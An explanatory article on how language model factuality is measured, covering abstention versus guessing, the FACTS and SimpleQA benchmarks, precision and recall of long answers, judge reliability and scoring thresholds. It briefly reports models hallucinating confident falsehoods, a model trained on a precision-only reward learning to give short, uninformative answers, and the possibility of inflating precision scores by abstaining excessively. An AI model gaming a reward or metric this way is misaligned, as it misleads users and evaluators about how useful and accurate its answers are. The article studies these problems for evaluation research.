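# Precision and coverage in language model factuality: abstaining when unsure versus answering more and erring more

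## Answering or abstaining when a model is unsure

Many people use large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts such as a date, a dosage or the name of a minor official. A model's knowledge of such facts is incomplete. When it lacks one, it can still produce an answer, which will often be false, or it can reply that it does not know. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination, and holding back an answer abstention.

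A model that answers more questions usually gets more of them right and more of them wrong. Model families seem to handle this tradeoff differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gemini models as more "recall-oriented" and OpenAI's GPT models as more "precision-oriented" on the image questions in FACTS, Google DeepMind's suite of factuality benchmarks. Roughly, Gemini's answers include more of the facts a reader needs, while GPT's answers contain fewer claims that conflict with the facts.

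### Short questions and their three outcomes

Most measurements use short questions, because short answers are easy to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm both correctly answer where Barack and Michelle Obama met. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched.

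A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. For the SimpleQA question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds, with a disclaimer, that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the answer up online.

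The three basic marks are enough for most purposes, but some tests use more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth for partly correct answers. For example, if the reference figure for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, an answer of "25" is accurate but less detailed than the question required.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Few people would dispute that order. The guidance doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and that depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot.

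### One hundred questions, answered two ways

In a hypothetical example, a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40, and it can tell the two groups apart.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions and is unsure about 40 of them. If it answers everything, it should get 54 of the other 60 right (90%) and 8 of the 40 right (20%), for a total of 62 correct and 38 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 unsure questions, it should get 54 right and 6 wrong, with 40 left blank.

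| | Answers everything | Abstains on the unsure 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 54 |
| Wrong | 38 | 6 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 62% | 54% |
| Attempted accuracy (correct ÷ attempted questions) | 62% | 90% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 38% | 6% |
| Attempt rate (attempted ÷ all questions) | 100% | 60% |

Both columns describe the same model and differ only in its policy. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the guessing policy 8 points ahead, while one that ranks by attempted accuracy would put it 28 points behind. Abstaining loses 8 correct answers and avoids 32 wrong ones, or four errors avoided for each correct answer lost. Whether abstaining is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

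Each row of the table can be misleading on its own. Accuracy gives an unanswered question and a wrong answer the same score. Attempted accuracy ignores unanswered questions, so a model could score close to 100% by answering only the few it is most likely to get right, though nobody would want to use it. The error rate has a similar flaw, because a model that never answers has an error rate of zero.

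A "hallucination rate" means little without its formula, because papers define the term differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for the error rate, which is 38% for the guessing policy and 6% for the cautious one. Jackson and colleagues instead divide the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partly correct or blank. By their definition, the rate is 100% (38 out of 38) for the guessing policy and 13% (6 out of 46) for the cautious one. Theirs is a reasonable measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer.

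Real models can differ about as much as the two columns do. OpenAI reports SimpleQA results for two of its small models. The older, o4-mini, left 1% of questions unattempted, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, left 52% unattempted, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but their error rates differ by 49 percentage points. The two models were trained separately, though, so a greater willingness to say "I don't know" may not explain the whole gap.

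### Confidence, calibration and the cutoff

The invented model could identify the 40 questions it was likely to get wrong, but a real model needs some signal of confidence to do this. Wei and colleagues tried two. They asked models to state, as a percentage, how likely their answer was to be correct. They also put the same question to a model 100 times and counted how often its most common answer came up.

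Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their confidence.

To abstain well, a model needs to be more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee this. If the invented model reported 62% confidence on all 100 questions, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it gets 62% of them right, but it would have no way to choose which questions to skip.

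Given such a signal, a system can simply answer when its confidence is at or above a cutoff and abstain otherwise. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes the risk–coverage curve as the standard way to evaluate it. The horizontal axis shows the share of questions the system answers, and the vertical axis shows "risk", the share of those answers that are wrong. The 100 questions give two points on such a curve, 10% risk at an attempt rate of 60% and 38% risk at 100%.

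Lowering the cutoff moves the system to the right along the curve, and risk usually rises. But if confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, and abstaining would discard the same proportion of right and wrong answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) likewise says only that a system that answers fewer queries "can achieve lower risk".

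### Long answers, and two meanings of "coverage"

A long response, such as a several-paragraph biography of a scientist, may contain both true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text would be uninformative. Evaluators usually split the text into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example of a response that splits into 14 such claims.

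*FactCorrector* (2026) gives the standard formulas for factual precision and recall. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number needed for a complete answer, and is capped at 100%. If 11 of 14 claims are supported and K is 20, precision is 11/14, or 79%, and recall is 11/20, or 55%.

Now suppose the model had left out every claim it was unsure of, removing the 3 unsupported claims and 2 true ones. Precision would rise to 100% (9 out of 9) and recall would fall to 45% (9 out of 20). This is the same choice as in the 100 questions, but here the reader sees only a shorter biography, with no sign that the model left anything out.

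Counting supported claims against a fixed K treats all facts alike, so an answer could reach K with trivia. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds a list of reference facts from documents about the topic and measures how many of the important and relevant ones the answer includes. Similarly, for image questions in the FACTS suite, human annotators list the facts that a satisfactory answer must contain, and "Coverage" measures whether an answer contains them.

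That name is ambiguous, because in selective prediction "coverage" means the share of questions a system answers. A model that answers every question with one sentence that gives little detail would have high coverage in this sense but could have low coverage in the other. To avoid confusion, "fact coverage" here means whether a long answer contains the facts that a complete answer needs, and "attempt rate" means the share of questions a model tries to answer. The FACTS suite also reports a "hedging rate" for its short questions, which is the share not attempted and would be 40% for the cautious policy in the table.

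Results for short answers may not carry over to long ones. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that give factual short answers also write factual long ones.

### Abstention and refusal

Abstention, in the narrow sense that matters for factuality, means declining to answer because the model is unsure. This differs from a refusal, in which the model declines for a reason unrelated to ignorance. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but decline because its developer's policy forbids it.

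The literature often uses "abstention" both for declining to answer when unsure and for refusing on safety grounds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: something about the question, a lack of knowledge or confidence in the model, or a conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. This broad definition suits a survey better than a study of factual errors, because a developer could raise its model's abstention rate just by tightening its safety rules. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It excludes refusals over policy, safety or copyright and studies questions that nobody could answer definitively as they stand.

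One of their examples is a dog owner who says a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so the model ought to ask. More medical knowledge would not help. SimpleQA's questions are different because each has a known answer, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has it.

Test scores do not always distinguish abstaining because of uncertainty from refusing for policy reasons. Under the SimpleQA-style grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an admission of not knowing, a refusal and a reply too vague to make a factual claim all count as "not attempted". Policy refusals are presumably rare on questions about football matches and engineering awards, but they may not be on medical or legal questions, where a low attempt rate could reflect caution about liability as much as doubt about the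 facts.

### Where a model's habits come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and either could affect how it behaves when unsure.

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model learns what text tends to look like, and a false birthday looks just like a true one. OpenAI compares the problem to labeling photos of pets with the pets' birthdays. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs because cats share visible features, but it can't work out a birthday from a photo. Similarly, a model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but obscure dates don't follow any.

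Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and can teach it when to stop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

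Lambert divides post-training into three parts. Instruction tuning shows the model examples of questions with good answers. Preference tuning trains it toward answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

Preference tuning is the part that critics most often suspect of discouraging "I don't know". In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and returns a single number, r, for how good it is. The training fits these numbers so that

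P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two answers have equal scores, raters are predicted to split evenly between them. When answer A leads by 2 points, raters are predicted to choose it about 88% of the time. The main model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

This procedure checks whether an answer is true only if the raters do. If they tend to choose a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, the reward model will score guesses higher and the main model will learn to guess, but if they look things up and mark down errors, the main model will learn to be more cautious. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't establish whether the charge against preference tuning is correct, and there is some evidence against it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues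 (2025) cite work in which this kind of training reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The first question is how large the tradeoff is in real models, where the ratio may be very different from the invented example's four errors avoided per correct answer lost. The second is whether the tradeoff is necessary. A model that learned the answers to some of the 40 hard questions would make fewer errors without answering less, and a model that got better at recognizing which of its guesses were right might do the same. The third is how much of the guessing comes from developers' choices about which tests to try to score well on or which answers to teach their models to prefer.

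## Contradictions and fact coverage in long answers

Each of the 100 invented questions had a short answer that was either right or wrong. A question about a photograph usually gets a longer reply, which can be mostly right but wrong in one detail, or entirely true but missing what the person wanted to know. FACTS Multimodal, the image test in the FACTS suite, scores these two problems separately. Cheng and colleagues saw the contrast between "recall-oriented" Gemini models and "precision-oriented" GPT models on this test.

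### How FACTS Multimodal marks an answer

The test has 1,522 questions about images. The developers published 711 of them and kept 811 private to make it harder to tune a model to the test. Depending on the question, the model must describe an image, read a chart, identify an object or reason about a scene.

For each question, human annotators wrote a rubric, which is a list of relevant facts. They marked a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer has to include it, and as non-essential if it only adds context. An automated judge compares the model's answer with the rubric and gives two yes/no verdicts:

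- Coverage: does the answer include the essential facts?
- No contradiction: is the answer free of claims that conflict with the rubric, common knowledge or the image?

An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts no fact, essential or non-essential. Leaving out a non-essential fact does not count against it.

In one example, a question asked for an elaborate description of a mural by Kay Rosen that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet. The rubric had four essential facts, including that the H and the I are yellow and spell "hi", and the model's answer covered all four. But the answer also placed the artist's signature in small white text in the bottom right corner of the mural. According to a non-essential fact in the rubric, the name is in black text below the mural, so the judge found a contradiction and the answer failed. The judge named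 no other problem, and the answer didn't need to mention the signature.

Another question shows a locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The model correctly named it as Sonora–Baja California 2203, but wrote that the locomotive's model line dated from 1939 and this unit from 1945, while the rubric gives 1949. The answer therefore missed one of its two essential facts and was also counted as containing a contradiction. (The question is a little unfair, since "introduced" could refer to the model line.) A mistake about an essential fact can lower both fact coverage and the no-contradiction rate, whereas a mistake about an optional detail lowers only the no-contradiction rate.

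The rules have no separate mark for "I don't know". Such a reply would pass the verdict on contradictions but count as inaccurate, because it covers none of the facts and so fails the verdict on coverage.

### Fifteen models compared

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models from four companies. In its announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Google DeepMind notes that scores on the image test were generally the lowest of the four in the suite. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed both verdicts on fewer than half the questions.

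The table shows four of the models. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, with each score taken as the share of answers that passed. For example, 59.9% of GPT-5's answers were complete and 44.1% passed both verdicts, so 15.8% were complete but contained a contradiction.

| Model | No-contradiction rate | Fact coverage | Accuracy (passes both) | Complete, with a contradiction | No contradiction, incomplete | Fails both |
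|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.1% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to trade off avoiding contradictions against covering the facts. Their accuracies differ by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each, and their answers fail both verdicts about equally often. But GPT-5 more often gives an answer that has no contradictions but is incomplete, while Gemini 2.5 Pro more often gives a complete answer with something false in it. Similarly, all three Gemini models have higher fact coverage and lower no-contradiction rates than any of the four numbered GPT models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1). OpenAI's o3 is an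 exception in its family, with scores of 55.7% and 62.2% that are closer to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash than to those of GPT-5.

Grok 4's no-contradiction rate is half of GPT-5's, and its fact coverage is slightly lower too, so it doesn't appear to be trading one for the other. Claude 4.5 Opus beats its predecessor, Claude 4.1 Opus, by 7.5 points on coverage and 1.9 points on no-contradiction rate. Across all 15 models, the two scores have a positive correlation of about +0.5, whereas we would expect a negative one if avoiding contradictions generally reduced coverage. The relationship is loose, and without the two Grok models the correlation falls to about +0.3. But a positive correlation is what we would expect if models differ mostly in how well they read images and how much they know, because a model that knows the locomotive's date does better on both verdicts.

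Among the eight most accurate models, the correlation reverses to about −0.7. This is weaker evidence of a tradeoff than it seems, because all eight come from Google or OpenAI and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those two companies. Selecting models by accuracy also helps create a negative correlation, since a model with mediocre coverage can only make the top eight if it has few contradictions. The comparison does suggest that when two models are about equally capable, one can give more complete answers and the other more cautious ones. It can't show what would happen if OpenAI made GPT-5's answers more complete, because every row is a different model.

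Newer results are hard to compare with these. Google DeepMind's March 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, reports a FACTS score of 40.6% for that model and 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These are averages over the whole suite, with no separate figures for contradictions and coverage. The card also reports 33.7% for GPT-5 mini, whereas Cheng and colleagues reported 45.9%, so mixing scores from the two sources would be risky.

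### Length and the chance of an error

The answer about the mural failed because of one unnecessary sentence. In general, the more claims an answer makes, the more chances it has to contain an error. Suppose each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is then free of errors with probability

0.97ⁿ

which is 74% for 10 claims, 54% for 20 and 40% for 30. To bring the 30-claim answers back up to 74%, the model would need to be right about 99% of the time on each claim.

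A small difference in length could therefore explain the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models avoid contradiction on 97% of claims, answers of about 14 claims would give a no-contradiction rate of 64.7%, and answers of about 17 would give 58.8%. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues' table of scores does not include answer lengths.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on biographies written by GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* and found that a claim was slightly more likely to be false right after a false one (a correlation of about 0.1), with no detectable effect on claims further along. Independence is therefore a decent approximation within a single answer.

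Treating every claim as equally likely to be right is a worse approximation across topics, because models know some subjects much better than others. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of correct facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. When errors cluster in the hard questions, more of the other answers are error-free. For example, if a model is right on 99% of claims for half of its questions and 95% for the other half, the average is still 97%, but 48% of 30-claim answers are error-free instead of 40%. For 10-claim answers the figure is 75%, so length still matters a lot.

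Claims in longer answers also seem to be less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people, changing only the requested number of words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

They tested three explanations for the decline:

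- Early errors might cause later ones. To test this, they altered the first sentence of each biography to make it false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The rest of the text was no less accurate (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original sentence).
- A long text might itself make accuracy harder to maintain. They had the model write about a person's career in 200 words after a section on early life, and varied the length of that first section. Precision in the career section barely moved, from 92.5% to 92.3%.
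- The model might run out of things it knows well. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the words between early life and career raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3%, and the other pairs of topics gave similar gains.

The third explanation fits best. A model can write a short biography using only the facts it recalls most reliably, but a long one requires less reliable material. The experiment tested only one model, which is now old, and a newer model might write longer answers before running out of reliable facts.

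If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the facts added between 100 and 500 words were still correct. Cutting the long biographies back to 100 words would therefore have removed eight or nine true facts for every false one. In the invented example, by contrast, abstaining removed four errors for every correct answer lost. Shortening an answer is a crude way to avoid errors compared with removing the specific claims in which the model has low confidence.

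Models also differ in how accurate and complete their answers are for their length. *Beyond Precision* measured both precision and recall for six models. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the reference list, with a precision of 28.6% and a recall of 44.4%. GPT-4o mini made 5.2, with a precision of 38.6% and a recall of 42.6%. Gemini made more claims, but its recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. *Beyond Precision* finds a tradeoff only for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the wordiest of the six, and concludes that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality. The result also gives some independent support to the idea that Gemini models tend to say more.

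The FACTS image scores mainly reflect how much a model says once it starts answering, rather than whether it attempts a question at all, so they don't establish that GPT models say "I don't know" more often than Gemini models. The suite's tests of short questions, with and without web search, measure that directly.

### How reliable the judge is

The image scores depend on an automated judge, which Cheng and colleagues compared with human annotators. They report its performance as a macro F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

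F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 for passes and the F1 for failures, and 100 would mean perfect agreement with the humans. The judge scored 72.3 on coverage and 78.2 on contradictions.

Humans agreed with 63.4% of the contradictions the judge reported. The judge detected 78.3% of the contradictions that humans found, but it also reported contradictions in 17.7% of the cases where humans found none.

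If these error rates applied equally to every model, they would hide differences more than create them. With a true no-contradiction rate of q, the judge would record

0.823q + 0.217(1 − q) = 0.217 + 0.606q

so a true gap of 10 points between two models would show up as about 6. The 5.9-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would then understate the real one.

But the error rates probably aren't equal. In the comparison with humans, the judge passed only 64.2% of the answers that humans considered complete, meaning they contained at least half the essential facts. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage score could be at most 64.2%, even if all its answers were complete, but the judge gave it 67.7%. Unless the published scores use a different cutoff, the judge must have passed Gemini's answers more readily than those in the comparison. Perhaps Gemini states the key facts in a way that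 is easier to match to a rubric.

Judge models can also favor answers from related models. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score each other's answers, and found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. A bias of that size on the image test would be larger than the accuracy gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about half as large as their gap in contradictions. It could not explain why Grok 4 is more than 30 points behind GPT-5. Rankings of models a few points apart are therefore unreliable, but the large differences are probably real.

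### High precision from saying little

Scoring coverage alongside contradictions is fairly recent. In 2023, Min and colleagues popularized claim-by-claim scoring with FActScore, which measures only precision. They asked models for biographies, split each one into atomic facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

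FActScore leaves out biographies that the model declines to write. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If declined biographies scored zero, ChatGPT would fall to 50.0% and InstructGPT to 42.3%, cutting ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to 8. Zero is arguably too harsh, since declining to write a biography is better than making one up, but the example shows how much a precision score can depend on what a model leaves unanswered. Min and colleagues pointed this out and warned that a model could raise its score by abstaining too often or writing fewer facts.

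Models can learn the same shortcut in training. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded a model only for factual precision, it learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well would let a model score well by adding irrelevant ones. In one early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer was precise and detailed but nearly useless, because it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

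FACTS Grounding, the test that Jacovi and colleagues introduced, penalizes answers that say too little. The model has to write a long answer based only on a document supplied with the prompt. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so without this rule the safest strategy would be to say almost nothing. For example, a model asked to summarize why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that reply, but the reply gives no reasons for the fall. The judges mark such answers "ineligible", and these answers count as inaccurate.

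In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judge models agreed. The rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models, dropping Gemini 1.5 Flash to second place. It is a weak safeguard because the judges' macro F1 scores for spotting ineligible answers, measured against human labels, ranged from only 55 to 61, and because Jacovi and colleagues meant it to remove only the worst answers. An answer that gives two of five reasons might well pass.

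FACTS Grounding is thus mostly a test of precision, yet the "precision-oriented" GPT models don't lead it. In the updated version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and GPT-4.1 45.6%. These scores suggest that GPT models don't favor precision on every task as they do on image questions, although FACTS Grounding is a different kind of task, in which a true statement from outside the document counts as an error.

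*VERISCORE* (2024) combines precision and recall in one number, F1@K, which it takes from an earlier system named SAFE. F1@K uses the F1 formula above but measures recall against K, the number of facts that a complete answer needs. VERISCORE sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test.

The choice of K, which reflects an assumption about how much a reader needs, can decide which answer scores higher. The earlier biography had 11 supported claims out of 14, and the trimmed version had 9 out of 9. With K at 20, the full version scores 65% and the trimmed one 62%. With K at 10, the full version scores 88% and the trimmed one 95%. If K is set by the median answer, it also rises when the models in the comparison are wordy, whether or not readers want more.

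In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual. The choice of K, the judge model and the source of evidence each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. They also found that common metrics count true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

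Measuring true recall requires a complete list of the facts that matter, and most topics have no such list. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 races. Timing data record when each driver stopped, which tires they changed to and where they finished, so a program can list every fact of these types that an explanation of a team's strategy should mention. Santillana gave models the data, asked them to explain strategic decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and measured how many of the listed facts they stated correctly. The results for two of the six leading models are below.

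| Model and language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3, Portuguese | 88.7% | 46.2% | 60.8% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, Portuguese | 81.5% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| grok-4.3, English | 87.8% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, English | 89.7% | 73.0% | 80.5% |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 was the most precise of the six models but also the least informative. It left out more than half of the facts, which gave it the lowest F1 score. Claude Sonnet had the highest F1 score despite being the least precise, so ranking the models by precision alone would have reversed their positions.

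The English results don't follow the same pattern, because grok-4.3 had the highest recall and the second-highest precision, while Claude Sonnet had the highest precision and the second-highest F1. So two models that look like opposite ends of a tradeoff in one language can look like the two best models in another. The English comparison is flawed because a content filter blocked about a third of the prompts for grok-4.3 and one other model. Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, and again the most precise model was not the most complete, though the effect was smaller because a forecast has fewer facts to leave out.

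When Santillana tried a prompt that requested every fact the data could support, average recall in English fell from 60% to 47%. Most of that drop came from grok-4.3, which went from 84% to 27%. A model is unlikely to state a third as many facts when asked for all of them, and Santillana warns that failures in the scoring software can register as missing facts, so some of this drop may not be real. Two of the other four models improved by about 10 points, which suggests that they may have left out some facts because the original prompt didn't ask for all of them.

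## How scoring rules set the point at which guessing pays

Whether the invented model was right to give up 8 correct answers to avoid 32 errors depends on the penalty for an error.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

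p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A test designer can choose t by setting the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). The table's last two columns give the total points for the invented model's two policies.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answers everything | Abstains on the unsure 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −52 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −280 | 0 |

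Kalai and colleagues suggest using the last three thresholds in tests. Their 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. Their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.

The two policies tie at L = 0.25, where the 8 extra correct answers offset the 32 extra errors. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 20%, which is the model's chance of being right on the unsure questions. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, which is the model's chance of being right on the other 60, so the cautious policy scores the same as answering nothing. For any penalty between 0.25 and 9, the model should answer the 60 and skip the 40. The range is this wide because the invented model has only two levels of confidence. A real model has many, so even a small change in the penalty would usually change what it should do on some questions.

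### Chow's rule

Chow derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow.

Chow's version uses penalties instead of points. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and something in between for a rejection. The system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below the rejection penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, which means answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The system doesn't have to distinguish an 88% chance from a 96% chance, because it should answer in both cases.

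A penalty of L can be converted to a rejection cost. Under the penalty, an abstention earns 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error earns 1 + L points less. The rejection cost is the ratio of these two differences, 1/(1 + L), which equals 1 − t, so a penalty of L = 4 is the same as a rejection cost of 0.2. Some papers use a third version. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t points for a correct answer and takes away t for a wrong one. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. All three versions lead to the same decisions.

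Whether a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile also depends on the kind of question. On a yes/no question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a penalty of 1 or less never gives a model a reason to abstain. On a question about an obscure date, the model's best guess might have a 2% chance, and even a small penalty makes abstaining worthwhile. For systems that learn yes/no distinctions from error-free examples, Jiang proves that the option to abstain doesn't help up to a threshold of 0.5. Above that, it can reduce expected loss by at most a factor of 1/(2(1 − t)), or 5 at a threshold of 0.9. The factor of 5 matches the difference between a coin flip and an abstention. At L = 9, an error falls 10 points short of a perfect score, so a coin flip falls short by 5 on average, and an abstention by 1.

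### Thresholds hidden in published metrics

Most benchmarks don't state a penalty for wrong answers, but each metric implies a point at which guessing improves the expected score. We can find it by working out whether attempting a question the model would have left blank raises that score. Below, C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, A the number attempted and N the number of questions. We leave out partly correct answers for now.

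| Metric | Formula | Attempting one more question helps when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | above 0 |
| F1 | 2C / (N + A) | above half the current F1 |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (C − W) / N | above 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | C / A | above the current attempted accuracy |
| Error rate | W / N | never high enough |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | W / (N − C) | never high enough |

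Accuracy is the case L = 0, so a model maximizes it by answering every question. Attempted accuracy encourages too much abstaining, because any answer less certain than the current average lowers it. Cheng and colleagues report both measures for the short questions in FACTS, along with F1, which combines them.

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which simplifies to the formula in the table. Attempting one more question adds 1 to A for certain and adds p to C on average. F1 therefore rises on average when

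2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A)

which simplifies to p > C/(N + A), or half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the equivalent result for classifiers with calibrated probabilities, whose best cutoff is half of the highest F1 they can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, the threshold can't exceed 50%. Wei and colleagues warn that a guess with a better than 50% chance always raises F1. That is true, but F1 usually favors much wilder guesses as well.

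Lipton and colleagues point out that the threshold also depends on the rest of the test. With its cautious policy, the invented model has an F1 of 67.5%, so a guess needs a 34% chance of being right to be worthwhile, and the model should skip the 40 questions it is unsure about. On a test of only those 40 questions, its F1 would be at most 20% and the threshold at most 10%, so it should answer them all.

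F1 therefore penalizes guessing least when a model knows little. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of the questions blank and had an F1 of 8.2%. Guessing would have raised its F1 wherever it had more than a 4.1% chance of being right. GPT-4o mini answered almost everything, got 90.5% of the questions wrong and had a slightly higher F1, 8.6%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones instead gives Haiku −14.5 and GPT-4o mini −81.9.

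Jackson and colleagues use that subtraction to calculate the Omniscience Index, with L = 1 and therefore a threshold of 50%. Their benchmark also scores partly correct answers as 0, the same as an abstention, so strictly speaking a guess raises the expected score when it is more likely to be fully correct than wrong. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their 2025 paper. They acknowledge this as a limitation and note that no model came close to never answering, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

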